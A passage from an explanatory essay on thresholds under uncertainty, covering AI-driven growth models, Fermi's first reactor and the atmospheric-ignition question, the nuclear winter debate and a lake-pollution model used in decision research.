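The table applies this formula to several shares of the economy. Software is about 2 per cent of American output, and Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at about a third.

| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive labour (33%) | Half the economy | 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
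| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 8,000 |

As with research effort, the outcome depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. Automating 95 per cent of the economy roughly doubles output in the top row and multiplies it by 8,000 in the bottom row. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their March 2026 version. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19 per cent, which is the result for a σ of 0.2.

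### Two calibrations, 0.95 and 2.06

Jones and Tonetti then let growth fund research, research improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The number Φ measures the strength of this feedback. If human tasks dwindle but never disappear, growth settles at a steady rate when Φ is below 1 and explodes when it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model once to the whole private business sector and once to the computer industry. The second calibration assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have.

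| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The private business figure is too close to 1 to establish the regime. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ:

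Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / output growth

Each year, people improve by 0.5 per cent, machines take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks and output grows by 3 per cent. With σ at 0.3, Φ is 0.98. Raising σ to 0.32, or the automation rate to 1.75 per cent, brings Φ to 1. Raising σ to 0.5 brings it to 1.3. If ChatGPT overstated automation by a factor of two, Φ is about 0.6 with σ at 0.3.

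Few decisions depend on whether all tasks are eventually automated. Jones and Tonetti ran the private business calibration with all tasks eventually automated, with 3 per cent never automated, and with human tasks dwindling towards zero. Growth explodes in the first run and falls towards 0.5 per cent a year in the second, but the three runs are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Even with a Φ of 0.95, the steady growth rate is 19 per cent a year, but the economy takes a very long time to approach it.

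The choice between the two calibrations matters much more. Growth of 10 per cent in 2040 would transform tax revenue, pensions and military budgets within the careers of today's officials. The computer calibration's growth figure for 2040 also rose within weeks, to 13 per cent in slides from May (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

Nordhaus's capital-share test would give no warning if human tasks dwindled but never disappeared. In that case, the computer calibration leads to an explosion while capital's share of income stays near 37 per cent. A government waiting for that share to rise could miss the acceleration, although it would see growth itself increase.

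### Whether the past is a guide to automation

The case for the slower calibration is that many great inventions have not raised the growth rate. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, both before and after the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist recounts Jones's point that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

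Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) questions whether AI will follow the same pattern. It accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but expects it to give fast growth if automation comes sooner. The post expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because robots could do general human labour by about 2030. It also argues that σ stops mattering once human workers are no longer the weak links, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show AI's effect.

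This disagreement is about the pace of automation, especially of physical work, and general-purpose robots would be better evidence on it than a more precise estimate of Φ. But a robot that works well in one warehouse wouldn't settle it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people are likely to keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night.

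Jones doesn't take slow growth as a reason to delay safety work. Weak links hold back the benefits of AI because many things have to go right together, but an attacker may need only one new capability to do serious harm. American agencies typically value a life at $10 million, and at that value avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000. Jones calculates that if AI poses such a risk over two decades, spending about 5 per cent of national income a year to remove it would be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be, which could change the answer greatly, but it doesn't depend on whether growth ever explodes.

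## The first nuclear reactor and the fear of igniting the air

For the models of AI research and of whole economies, researchers have to infer the threshold from old data. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, faced two physical thresholds. They deliberately crossed the first after measuring their distance from it at every stage. Crossing the second would have burned the atmosphere, so they couldn't go near it and had to show by calculation that no bomb could reach it.

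### Measuring k in piles too small to work

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, like the reproduction number in an epidemic. A chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Many neutrons never cause a fission, because other material absorbs them or they escape through the reactor's surface. A larger reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rises with size. If the materials are too impure, though, k stays below 1 at any size.

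In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago planned to reach the threshold with a stack, or pile, of graphite bricks containing lumps of uranium. In an account on the Nuclear Museum's website, Fermi recalls that the project first built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction.

In the small piles that Fermi's group used to measure k, neutron sources sat near the base. The number of neutrons fell exponentially with height, and it fell more slowly in materials that multiplied them better. Let b be the height over which the number falls to about 37 per cent, a the width of the pile and L a measure of how far neutrons travel. An infinitely large pile of the same material would then have

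k = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) reports that b was 62.7 centimetres in a pile of uranium oxide and ordinary graphite, which gives a k of 1.032. With purer graphite, b rose to 64.5 centimetres and k to 1.039. Uranium metal raised k to about 1.07, but the group had only about six tons of it.

Purer graphite raised k by less than 1 per cent, but it would have reduced the volume of an all-oxide pile by a third. A sphere reaches the threshold at a radius of πL/√(k − 1), which is 4.7 metres for the first material and 4.1 metres for the second.

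### Approaching the threshold layer by layer

Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. Below the threshold, each one starts a chain that dies out after producing 1 + k + k² + … neutrons, counting the first. The sum is 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and infinite at k = 1. The neutron count in an unfinished pile therefore shows how close it is to the threshold.

As the full-sized pile grew, the group left a piece of indium foil near its centre every night and measured the foil's radioactivity the next morning. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading. The result fell as the pile grew, and the pile would reach the threshold when the result hit zero. If the material's k had been exactly 1, the result would have stayed the same. The last column below, which is not in Fermi's report, extends a straight line through each result and the one above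 it.

| Layers built | Foil reading | Radius squared ÷ reading | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi put the threshold at about the 56th layer. When the pile was less than half built, a straight-line extrapolation gave an estimate within about nine layers of that. The early estimates erred on the safe side, predicting that the pile would reach the threshold sooner than it did.

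The small piles were a less accurate guide. The group had planned a roughly spherical pile, but it reached the threshold before the sphere was complete. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, this showed that the earlier estimates of k had been too low. Fermi put the error at about 0.003 or 0.004. The finished pile, one layer past the threshold, had a k of 1.0006, so the error was five to seven times the amount by which k exceeded 1. If the group had relied on its estimates instead of taking readings, it would have crossed the threshold several layers before it expected to.

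The group also took precautions against crossing the threshold by accident. Well before the 56th layer, it put neutron-absorbing cadmium strips into slots in the pile and took them out only once a day to check progress. Any one strip was enough to keep k below 1. In the finished pile, weights would pull two safety rods into place if the neutron count passed a set limit.

On 2 December 1942 the group removed all but one of the strips, and the physicist George Weil drew out the last one in stages on Fermi's orders. At each stage below the threshold, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, taking longer to do so as k approached 1. That afternoon it kept rising. According to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, the reactor ran for 28 minutes before Fermi ordered a rod back in at 3:53 p.m. Its power had reached about half a watt.

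### Why the reactor was slow enough to control

With all the cadmium out, the neutron count doubled about once a minute. At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons, so each generation lasted about a twentieth of a second on average. Most neutrons in a graphite pile cause the next fission much sooner, in about a thousandth of a second.

The average is so much longer because a few neutrons are released late. Fermi mentions only "a small percentage", but later measurements put the share at about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235. These delayed neutrons come from fragments of the split nucleus that take time to decay, about 13 seconds on average. Without them, the reaction in a pile with the same k would have doubled every 1.2 seconds instead of every minute, too fast for anyone to control by hand.

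With them, control was fairly easy. When one of the strips was a centimetre from its critical position, the neutron count took about four hours to change by a factor of 2.7. An operator could hold the power steady just by moving a rod a centimetre or two every so often, mainly to compensate for changes in air pressure.

The delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction only while k is below about 1.0065. Above that, the fast neutrons can sustain the chain by themselves. At a k of 1.01, the pile's power would have doubled about five times a second. For someone operating a reactor, 1.0065 is therefore a more dangerous threshold than 1, and Fermi's pile was less than a tenth of the way from 1 to 1.0065. The growth rate depends on generation time as well as on k, which is why Ord wants AI companies to report the generation times of their feedback loops.

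The Nuclear Museum says the project chose a disused rackets court in the middle of the university campus after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely, although the scientists couldn't be sure of controlling the reaction. Asked what he would do if anything went wrong, Fermi said he would walk away, "leisurely". The slow growth makes the choice of site look less reckless, because at one doubling a minute there would have been time to put a strip back.

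### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalls checking the idea and finding it "incredibly unlikely".

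Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains it as a balance between energy gained and lost. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse into magnesium and helium, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). This energy heats the surrounding nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. The electrons radiate X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

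Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, which would have to be below 1 for the reaction to sustain itself. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse and release the full 17.7 MeV. Even with these assumptions, losses always exceeded gains. But the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, and Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the report's figure of "only about 1.6" just beyond 10 MeV.

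That margin is narrow for a calculation on which all life depends, but the temperature, 10 MeV or about 116 billion degrees, is far out of reach. Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at roughly one million degrees. The hot region would also need a radius of about 57 metres to capture the energy from fusion, and heating that much air to 116 billion degrees would take about a million times the energy of the first bomb. Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would fall short of sustaining themselves by a factor of at least 10²⁶.

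Bethe argued that the calculation didn't go far beyond what physicists already knew. The nuclei would have less energy than in ordinary laboratory experiments, and theory had predicted reactions at low energies well. A resonance, meaning an energy at which nuclei react unusually often, could raise the rate, but even the strongest possible resonance would leave it many powers of ten too low. Stars were further evidence, because they contain the same elements at about 20 million degrees and burn them very slowly. Bethe gave this argument less weight because astronomers' estimates of temperatures inside stars also depended on theory.

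Later work widened the margin. In the 1950s, according to Wiescher and Langanke, Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and found a lower rate than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the largest ever exploded.

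But the first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, before anyone had made these measurements. In October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the time of the test, because the conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

### Compton's odds of three in a million

In 1959, *The American Weekly* published an article by the novelist Pearl Buck based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage that made the article famous. According to that passage, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculation "proved the figures slightly less". If this is accurate, the project went ahead on an estimate only slightly below its limit, with no allowance for error.

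There are good reasons to doubt the figure attributed to Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton apparently never corrected the article. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. Horgan's retelling gives the number as one in three million, nine times smaller than the article's figure.

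The physicists who knew the calculations don't seem to have been worried. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Fermi jokingly taking bets, hours before the Trinity test, on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

Kent asks whether a risk of three in a million would have been acceptable, which is a more useful question than what Compton said. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths would have been about 7,000, without counting future generations. Kent argues that to be consistent with existing rules on radiation, the risk could be no more than about one in a million billion a year, even if future lives had no value. Kent wants societies to agree on such limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and to involve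 experts who have no stake in it. Otherwise the scientists running a project can choose a limit that it meets.

### What each method requires

The two problems have the same mathematical form. A pile gains neutrons from fission and loses them through absorption and escape, while hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as X-rays. But unlike the bomb designers, Fermi's group could find its threshold by approaching it.

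A stepwise approach works only if small versions of a system obey the same laws as the full-sized one and some reading changes noticeably before the threshold. The operators also need a way to reverse course, and growth just past the threshold has to be slow enough for them to use it. Fermi's pile met all these conditions, the last because delayed neutrons slowed the growth. Without delayed neutrons, the operators could have predicted the threshold from the foil readings just as well, but the final step would have been much more dangerous.

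Ruling out a threshold by calculation requires a theory that holds at every temperature the bomb could produce and an upper limit on the rate of every reaction that could matter. The inputs can be very rough if the margin is wide enough. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed to know only that nitrogen nuclei couldn't fuse more often than they assumed.

The harder requirement is a complete list of reactions. Bethe later insisted that ignition was "simply impossible", but Kent notes that the 1946 report left open a remote chance that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work. Los Alamos did miss an important reaction in another calculation. Its Castle Bravo bomb released 15 megatons in 1954 instead of the expected 6, largely because the designers had wrongly treated lithium-7 as inert. An error of that size, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded a safety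 factor of 1.6 but would hardly have mattered against one of 10²⁶.

Evidence from nature can help with reactions that nobody has thought of, as Bethe's comparison with stars did. Physicists used a similar argument around 2000, when critics feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing violent collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. This argument depended on assumptions about how such matter would form and whether it would survive. Kent reports that one group's upper limit on the risk ranged from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, depending on those assumptions.

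## Nuclear winter: a threshold announced and then withdrawn

The designers of the first atomic bomb could show that it was far too weak to ignite the air. In 1983 another group of scientists warned that existing arsenals could already cause what they called nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun for months and freeze the land below. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, roughly estimated how many warheads this would take and urged governments to cut their arsenals below that number. Other researchers soon abandoned the idea of a sharp threshold, but they still disagree about how severe the effect would be.

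### Smoke, dust and a column of air

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (Martin, 1988) traces the idea to a year earlier, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks were studying the ozone layer and realised that smoke from a nuclear war could absorb much of the sun's light. Turco and colleagues calculated how far temperatures would then fall. Their model followed light, heat and particles up and down a single column of air. It represented a planet covered entirely in land, with no oceans to moderate the cold (Ossoff, 2016). In simulated wars of several thousand megatons, light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C.

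The group modelled several dozen wars. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, summarised five of them.

| Targets | Yield in megatons | Explosions | What blocks the sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and military sites (baseline) | 5,000 | 10,400 | smoke and dust |
| Military sites | 3,000 | 2,250 | dust |
| Cities | 100 | 1,000 | smoke |
| Military sites, adverse assumptions | 5,000 | 700 | dust |
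| Cities and military sites, adverse assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | smoke and dust |

The 100-megaton war was the most surprising scenario. It used less than 1 per cent of the world's strategic megatonnage, yet in the model it cut average light in the Northern Hemisphere to a few per cent of normal, just as the baseline war did, with devastating effects on the climate. Sagan described it as the centres of 100 major cities burning, and Martin says people often took this to mean 100 bombs, when the scenario used 1,000.

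The group estimated the smoke by multiplying the area burnt by the fuel on it and by the share of burnt fuel that rises as smoke. In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city and 230,000 of suburb burn, producing about 137 million tonnes of smoke. For the 100-megaton war, the group assumed that 3.3 per cent of the burnt fuel rises as smoke, three times the baseline figure for inner cities. Even at that rate, 100 million tonnes of smoke would require 30,000 square kilometres of inner city to burn, two and a half times as much as in the baseline war, with a tenth as many bombs. Martin argues that any militarily realistic 100-megaton attack would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

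Martin also points out that wars of very different sizes produced fairly similar amounts of smoke. This made it look as if any attack beyond a certain size would set off the same climate catastrophe.

### Sagan's number

Sagan's article appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal for policymakers, while the *Science* paper was still in press. It described a "very rough threshold" at about 100 million tonnes of smoke, above which the effects would rapidly grow from minor to more severe. Sagan converted this into 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them. He calculated that the United States had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

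Two of Sagan's arguments relied on this number. The first was that a surprise attack would be suicidal, because destroying the other side's land-based forces would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, enough to bring nuclear winter to the attacker even if nobody fired back. The second was that no accident, miscalculation or mad leader could cause nuclear winter if the world's arsenals were well below the threshold. Sagan therefore called for cuts of more than 90 per cent. A 90 per cent cut would have left 1,800 warheads, near the top of the uncertain range for the threshold. Sagan thought prudent governments should assume a threshold below the bottom of that range, which would have meant cutting more than 97 per cent.

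Sagan was open about his uncertainty over where the threshold lay. A graph in the article shows a shaded transition zone, with a note that its boundaries are "more uncertain than shown". But most of the article's reasoning still assumes a sharp threshold rather than a gradual change.

A threshold also implies that a war below it would not cause nuclear winter. Sagan worried that a country might start a large nuclear war that stayed reliably below the threshold, hoping its victim would not retaliate for fear of crossing it. Countries with few weapons might also expand their arsenals to 500 weapons or more so that the great powers would take them seriously. In 1984, The Harvard Crimson's *Really Cold War* suggested that small battlefield weapons could stay below the threshold and still deter a Soviet invasion of Europe.

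### Three-dimensional models

By 1984 climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado had put smoke into a three-dimensional model with oceans and winds. In the model, the same layer of smoke cooled land between 30 and 60 degrees north by about 25 °C in July, 18 °C in April and only 4 °C in January. The cooling depended so much on the month that a single number of warheads could hardly describe the danger.

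Starley Thompson at NCAR and a group at Los Alamos then simulated a July war with different amounts of smoke. The table gives their results for the same band of land, along with a simple estimate of the share of direct sunlight that would get through. For an absorbing cloud, that share is e^(−d), where the depth d is proportional to the amount of smoke. The estimate uses a depth of 3 for 180 million tonnes, about what the NCAR modellers assumed.

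| Smoke (million tonnes) | Sunlight getting through | Cooling, NCAR | Cooling, Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37% | 14 °C | 10 °C |
| 170–180 | about 5% | 23 °C | 20 °C |
| 500–540 | less than 0.1% | 26 °C | 30 °C |

Sixty million tonnes of smoke caused between a third and a half as much cooling as roughly nine times that amount. The first 60 million tonnes already block most of the light, so adding more has less and less effect. If 100 million tonnes were a sharp threshold, 60 million should have caused little cooling.

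The Los Alamos group did find one effect that makes larger wars disproportionately bad. Rain normally washes smoke out of the air, but sunlight heats a thick smoke cloud, which rises and suppresses the rain that would remove it. At the removal rates forty days after a July war, 5 million tonnes of smoke would take 17 days to fall to about 37 per cent of its mass, 60 million tonnes would take 105 days, and 170 million tonnes would take 180. The smoke's lifetime rises steeply with the amount of smoke at first, but does not jump at 100 million tonnes.

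### The 1986 reappraisal

Thompson and his NCAR colleague Stephen Schneider published *Nuclear winter reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. Their improved model included rain, the clumping of smoke particles and the infrared radiation that smoke absorbs and emits. Including the infrared radiation alone made the simulated surface about 6 °C warmer. Ossoff says they expected a "nuclear fall" that would be apocalyptic only in the very worst case.

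The next issue carried several replies. Sagan objected that their graph showed the 1983 temperatures without the original paper's correction for oceans, and questioned whether the smoke would start so low and wash out so early. Turco didn't dispute the new temperatures but pointed out that even 5 to 10 °C of summer cooling would severely damage agriculture. George Rathjens and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that even "nuclear fall" might be an exaggeration, and that the other effects of a nuclear war would dwarf it.

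Thompson and Schneider rejected the threshold because cooling would vary greatly from place to place and nobody could know which targets a war would hit. They also warned against dismissing small changes, because a cooling of 3.5 °C between 10 and 30 degrees north might disrupt the monsoon and cause mass starvation. Sagan didn't give up the threshold in this exchange and still wanted arsenals below the level at which nuclear winter could conceivably occur.

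When many crops and regions fail at different temperatures, the world's total food supply falls gradually, even though particular crops in particular places have fairly sharp limits. Sagan wrote in his own article that a cooling of 1 °C would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada, while it would take 12 to 15 °C to eliminate wheat and corn in the United States.

### Famine below the threshold

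Newer models have restored much of the original alarm. In these models, smoke that reaches the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, can block sunlight for years. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews the simulations published since 2007. In one, a war between India and Pakistan puts 5 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans falls by about 12 per cent in the first year.

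In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues combined climate simulations with models of crops, livestock and fisheries to estimate how 5 to 150 million tonnes of smoke would affect food supplies. By the 2026 review's estimates, smaller wars could threaten 1 to 2 billion people with famine, and a war between the United States and Russia could starve about 6 billion. The second figure is based on the assumptions that international trade stops and that each country fully feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing, so it is closer to a measure of the food shortage than a forecast of deaths. But the models leave out fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and labour, and Robock and colleagues think the models probably underestimate the harm.

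Robock and colleagues say that the effects grow with the amount of smoke. Their simulated war, with about 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, produces five million tonnes of it, a twentieth of Sagan's critical amount. A country that had cut its arsenal to 400 warheads could have considered itself safely below Sagan's threshold while still being able to cause a worldwide famine. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, Physics Today, 2008) reported that modern models showed the predictions of the 1980s to be, if anything, too low.

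The main dispute now is over how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* contrasts two research groups. The Rutgers University group, which includes Robock and Xia, expects firestorms to carry soot into the stratosphere. The Los Alamos group finds firestorms highly unlikely, and without them hardly any soot would get that high. In a 2025 review, the US National Academies called for better data on the fuel in cities and on how fires spread through damaged buildings. A hundred small bombs on cities could cause a famine if the Rutgers group is right, but if the Los Alamos group is right, even a very large war might not cause a nuclear winter.

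### Two errors with different consequences

The 1983 studies overestimated the cooling over the first few weeks, judging by later models. Sagan also presented a gradual relation as a threshold. The overestimate was an ordinary scientific error that other researchers corrected within three years, but Sagan's threshold made the correction look more important than it was.

By early 1986 some researchers had cut their estimates of the fuel in cities by as much as a factor of three. A cut that large would reduce the baseline war's smoke from 137 million tonnes to about 46 million. If there were a threshold at 100 million tonnes, the war's effect on the climate would go from catastrophic to nearly harmless. In the NCAR results, where cooling changes gradually with smoke, cutting smoke from 180 to 60 million tonnes reduces the cooling only from 23 to 14 °C, which would still be a disaster for farming.

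Martin calls the sharp threshold "convenient for policy purposes" because it gave campaigners a target for cutting arsenals. It's hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to the backlash, since critics had other complaints. Sagan had announced nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million, almost eight weeks before the *Science* paper came out, and had raised the possibility of human extinction. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a page by the longtime critic Russell Seitz, quotes Rathjens calling the episode the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember.

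The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) finds that the idea of nuclear winter had "very little—if any—impact" on US nuclear strategy, and says scientific uncertainty was only part of the reason. The laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) attributes the loss of interest in the subject mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics. Robock and colleagues, by contrast, credit the research with helping to persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race. Both accounts could be true, because leaders can agree to cut arsenals without changing how their planners choose targets. The world had about 12,000 nuclear weapons in 2026, down from around 50,000 in 1983 but still far above Sagan's threshold.

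### Whether smaller arsenals needed a threshold

People had argued for smaller arsenals before the threshold was announced. In 1981 the former diplomat George Kennan proposed halving the world's arsenals as a first step and eventually cutting them by more than 84 per cent. Sagan also had an argument that didn't depend on a threshold. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments had publicly described an arsenal of about a thousand warheads as an unmistakable deterrent, and Sagan thought that considerably fewer would probably be enough. If that is right, any further warheads make a war worse without making it less likely, so it is sensible to get rid of them whether the harm rises gradually or all at once.

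Supporters of large arsenals disputed the claim about deterrence, which no climate model could settle. According to Martin, the US Department of Defense accepted that nuclear winter was a serious consideration and concluded that it made military strength even more important for preventing war. If deep cuts do make war more likely, the case for them depends on how climate harm varies with arsenal size. If the harm jumps at a threshold, most of the benefit comes from getting below it, so a cut that stops short may not be worth the added risk of war. Even a modest cut reduces the harm if it rises gradually with arsenal size.

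Sagan did need the threshold to be a number of warheads below which the worst could not happen. *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapons* (2018) proposes a limit that does not have to meet that condition. It argues that 100 warheads are enough to deter an attack, and that using more would do unacceptable damage to the attacking country's own society even if nobody retaliated. The limit therefore depends on how many warheads a country needs for deterrence and how much damage it is willing to suffer, much as the critical value for the safeguard in the first section depended on its lead time. If all nine nuclear-armed countries kept 100 warheads each, the world would have 900, which is still within the range that Sagan considered dangerous.

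## Polluting a lake that may not recover: methods for deep uncertainty

Sagan's threshold turned out to be a gradual slope, but some shallow lakes do have a sharp threshold, and the people who live beside them have to decide how much to pollute without knowing where it is. Phosphorus from sewage and fertiliser feeds algae, and once enough has built up, a clear lake can turn murky within a few years. This change, called eutrophication, may persist long after the pollution stops. A new treatment plant cut the phosphorus flowing into Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80 per cent in 1973, but Meyers records that the lake still lacked oxygen in 1981 because phosphorus was coming back out of the sediment.

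Researchers still use this problem as a standard test for methods of deciding under deep uncertainty. For example, *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) uses it to test a way of building decision models with AI.

### The lake equation

Let X be the amount of phosphorus in the water, in scaled units, and a the amount that flows in each year. Then

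X next year = X + a + X^q/(1 + X^q) − b × X

The last term is the phosphorus the lake loses, at rate b, when water flows out or particles settle. The fraction is the phosphorus that returns from the sediment. If the recycling exponent q is 2, recycling adds 0.01 a year when X is 0.1, but 0.5 a year when X is 1.

If the town stops all inflow, the lake clears only if it loses phosphorus faster than the sediment returns it. The point of no return is the level at which the two are equal. For q = 2 it is

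X_crit = (1 − √(1 − 4b²)) / (2b)

*Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* (Singh, Quinn and colleagues, 2018) uses a lake with b at 0.42, which gives a threshold of 0.54. The table also lists other values of b and the largest steady inflow at which a lake that starts clean stays clear.

| b | Point of no return | Largest safe steady inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.032 |
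| 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.046 |
| 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.054 |
| 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.065 |
| 0.51 | none | 0.070 |
| 0.55 | none | 0.083 |

When b is above 0.5, the number under the square root is negative and there is no point of no return. The loss rate therefore has its own threshold, which separates lakes that can be lost for good from lakes that always recover once inflow stops. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, distinguish irreversible lakes from "hysteretic" ones, which recover only after a very deep cut in pollution. At b = 0.55, for example, the lake turns murky if steady inflow exceeds 0.083, but inflow then has to fall below 0.047 before the lake clears.

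A town that intends to keep its lake clear hardly needs to know whether the loss rate, b, is above or below 0.5, because the safe inflow is 0.065 just below 0.5 and 0.070 just above it. Knowing this matters a great deal if the town plans to pollute now and clean up later. In that case, if 0.02 a year unavoidably flows in from natural sources, the threshold for recovery rises to about 0.52.

Recovery can also take far longer than towns plan for. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* describes research on Lake Mendota, where decades of fertiliser use have left phosphorus in the surrounding soil. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter concluded that the damage couldn't be reversed unless people substantially changed how they manage that soil.

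The approach to the threshold can be just as slow. Suppose b is 0.42 and inflow is a steady 0.05, about 8 per cent too much. Starting from clean water, X reaches 0.20 after 15 years and 0.26 after 30, rising by less than 0.004 a year in between. Anyone measuring it then might reasonably think the lake was levelling off. The lake passes the point of no return in the 53rd year, and seven years later X has more than doubled.

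### An optimum that depends on one estimate

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, asked how much a town should pollute a lake if it doesn't know the threshold. They compared maximising expected benefit, following the precautionary principle, and looking for a robust strategy. Their model lake is simpler than the one above. Each year it keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and receives about 0.1 from nature, give or take 0.04, plus whatever the town adds. Above the threshold, the sediment returns another 0.25 a year.

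The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution, because pollution comes with farms and businesses, and loses 10 for every year the lake is murky. Future gains and losses are discounted at 3 per cent a year. Evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, with a best estimate of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.138.

If the town fully trusts that estimate, its best plan is Strategy A. It starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year and raises that by up to 0.027 each year, toward a target that leaves a safety margin of 2.8 standard deviations of the natural inflow. With a threshold of 0.8, the target is 0.43 units a year and the lake settles at 0.66. But if the true threshold is 0.3, the first year's pollution takes the lake to about 0.44, well past it. Stopping all pollution then wouldn't bring the lake back below the threshold, because recycling and natural inflow alone would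 hold it at about 0.44. In this model, the town can undo a crossing only if the threshold is above about 0.44.

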